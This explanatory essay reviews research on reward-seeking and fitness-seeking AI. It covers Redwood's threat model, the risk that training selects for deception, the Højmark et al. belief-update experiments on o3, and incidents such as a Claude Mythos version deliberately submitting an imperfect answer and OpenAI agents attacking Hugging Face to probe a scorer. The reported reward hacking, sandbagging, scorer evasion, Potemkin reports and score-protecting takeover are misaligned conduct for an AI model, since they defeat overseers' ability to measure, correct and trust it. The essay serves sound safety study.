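In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that many fitness-seekers would be easier to satisfy than schemers. A schemer may need control over the whole world's resources to get what it wants, but a developer can easily give an agent a high score. The developer could promise the maximum score for as long as the agent appears to cooperate, which would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

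Copies of a reward-seeker also have little reason to protect one another. If the developer uses one copy to check another's work, the checker gains by reporting misconduct, because it cares only about its own reward. This check fails when the misconduct becomes too subtle for the developer to recognise, since the checker then expects no reward. Because a reward-seeker cares only about the present episode, it has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, and developers will probably catch it trying to raise its score while it is still too weak to do great harm.

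Influence-seekers have fewer of these advantages. They care about getting caught, and if one copy reports another's misconduct, the developer may withdraw both.

Even a fitness-seeker that never tries to seize power can do harm through poor work. If the delivery company asks the agent whether its robots are safe, an agent that wants a high score will produce a report that looks thorough to whoever grades it. Mallen calls this Potemkin work, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. He worries most about AI safety research, where mistakes are harder to detect than in work on making AIs more capable. This danger seems the most immediate, since current AIs already play down problems in their work and write code that recognises particular tests.

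He describes three other ways for things to go wrong. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal during a long task and pass it on to others through shared notes or memory. A criminal or another AI might bribe a fitness-seeker, because it takes so little to satisfy. And a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might take control just to make sure nobody could ever lower its score.

### Training away the visible kind

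Developers who catch a reward-seeker will want to get rid of it, and how they do so matters. Suppose 100 training runs produce 60 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers or schemers, and 30 agents with harmless motives. An honest test exposes 54 of the reward-seekers and none of the other agents. If the developer discards those 54, 46 agents remain. The harmless share rises from 30% to 65%, but the share of influence-seekers and schemers also rises, from 10% to 22%.

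Discarding agents is expensive, so the developer might instead train the 54 agents until they pass. Some may become harmless, but others may learn that the offer is a trick or come to want whatever keeps them in use, and all of them will then pass. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to play dead in a test, which shows that a filter can select for deceptive behavior even when the organisms have no intention to deceive.

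Mallen thinks that keeping the tests out of the training data is not enough, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the test results improve is still selecting agents that pass. He thinks a developer with plenty of time would not find this especially hard to avoid. But a developer racing against competitors has to choose between releasing a visibly untrustworthy agent, training it harder against the warning signs, and falling behind.

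### Is a general motive easier to learn?

All this assumes that training tends to produce fitness-seekers. A desire for reward is simple to state, but an agent that has it must still learn how to fix a bug and find out what the tests contain. The desire replaces only the agent's tendency to try to do well at whatever task it has, which is already simple. If the agent must learn the same programming skills either way, wanting reward makes it very little simpler, and thinking about the grader takes time. Pope expects trained systems to keep doing the kinds of things that earned them rewards, which amounts to expecting a kludge.

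The outcome may depend on whether thinking about the grader or relying on ordinary habits improves faster. Suppose an agent thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 40% when it relies on ordinary habits. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach in proportion to its success rate, the odds that the agent thinks about the grader grow by half every round. After 12 rounds, it does so in about 57% of attempts. But if its ordinary habits also reach a 60% success rate after five rounds, the share of attempts in which it thinks about the grader stays at about 7%.

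A wide variety of tasks makes it harder for an agent's habits to become as effective as reasoning about the grader. A habit that helps with fixing web pages may be useless for databases, so the agent has to learn habits for each separately, whereas thinking about what a grader will reward could help with both. A developer that trains an agent on thousands of different tasks may therefore be more likely to get a fitness-seeker than one that trains it on a single kind.

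The starting point of the process depends on what the agent has already learnt. If the agent initially thinks about the grader in only one attempt in 100,000, it takes 29 rounds instead of 12 before it does so in half of its attempts, which gives its habits much longer to improve. Language models start further along because their training data includes text about tests and grading.

Earlier training may also affect what an AI counts as itself, because people usually write about all the copies of a model as one character with one name. An AI that thought of itself this way might want reward for every copy, in later episodes as well as the current one. It would then have a reason to hide a trick for getting reward from its developer so that other copies could keep using it, and in practice the AI would behave much like a schemer.

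*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out AIs' reflection on their own motives, and that such reflection might matter more than selection. The model also leaves out culture, which explains much of what people want. AIs that share memories and messages could likewise pick up motives from one another after release.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

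An agent that wants a high score and one that wants to help behave alike whenever the grader rewards help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) distinguished between these motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote programs. If the first copy uses comprehensions much more than the second, the model is following the grader.

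The team described the grader's preference in documents rather than in the prompt, because a capable model might not have believed the prompt or might have recognised a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies couldn't just imitate one. The documents always gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because in early trials a model that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too.

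To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

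The team then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of those rivals, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the later model wasn't simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear in some task sets but weak or uncertain in others.

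The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
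|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The team usually measures such gaps in log-odds, where a rate R becomes ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. On that scale the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern. The late model was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so its good behaviour in an ordinary test would have been weak evidence of what it would do under a different grader.

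These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The method also can't distinguish an AI that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to another goal, since both do what the grader rewards.

Another experiment bears on whether training produces a general motive or a kludge. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the tests. This is reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues gave both models the documents about coding style, which never mentioned editing tests. In short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference about lists was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. A habit of editing tests would not by itself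 explain why the model followed that preference so closely. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the same kind of training can have a much weaker effect.

### Signs of score-seeking outside these experiments

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other developers and testers. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. This resembles an influence-seeker's caution more than a simple wish for the highest score, but one episode can't establish a lasting motive.

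Two results from 2025 are relevant to the warning about training away visible misconduct. In one, models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations. In the other, training against scheming carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The second result is what we would expect if the model had learned what graders punish instead of losing the motive to scheme, though it doesn't prove it.

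METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't tell from this number alone how common such behaviour is, or how much of it was aimed at getting a high score.

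In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. Many of the agents involved had tasks that they could not complete as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they worked hard to get round this check, although as far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't included one. Like the late version of o3, they acted on their beliefs about the grader.

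Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An AI that wanted only its own reward in the current episode would not normally do that. Some of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of a good score, but METR also found a general inclination to help other agents. The attack therefore fits a mixture of motives better than pure reward-seeking.

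Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the scorer and only rarely to deceive people. This is evidence against long-term scheming, although an agent's written reasoning may not reveal all its motives. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, so we can't tell from their work whether reinforcement learning had given the agents a general desire for high scores or a collection of habits that led to the same attack.
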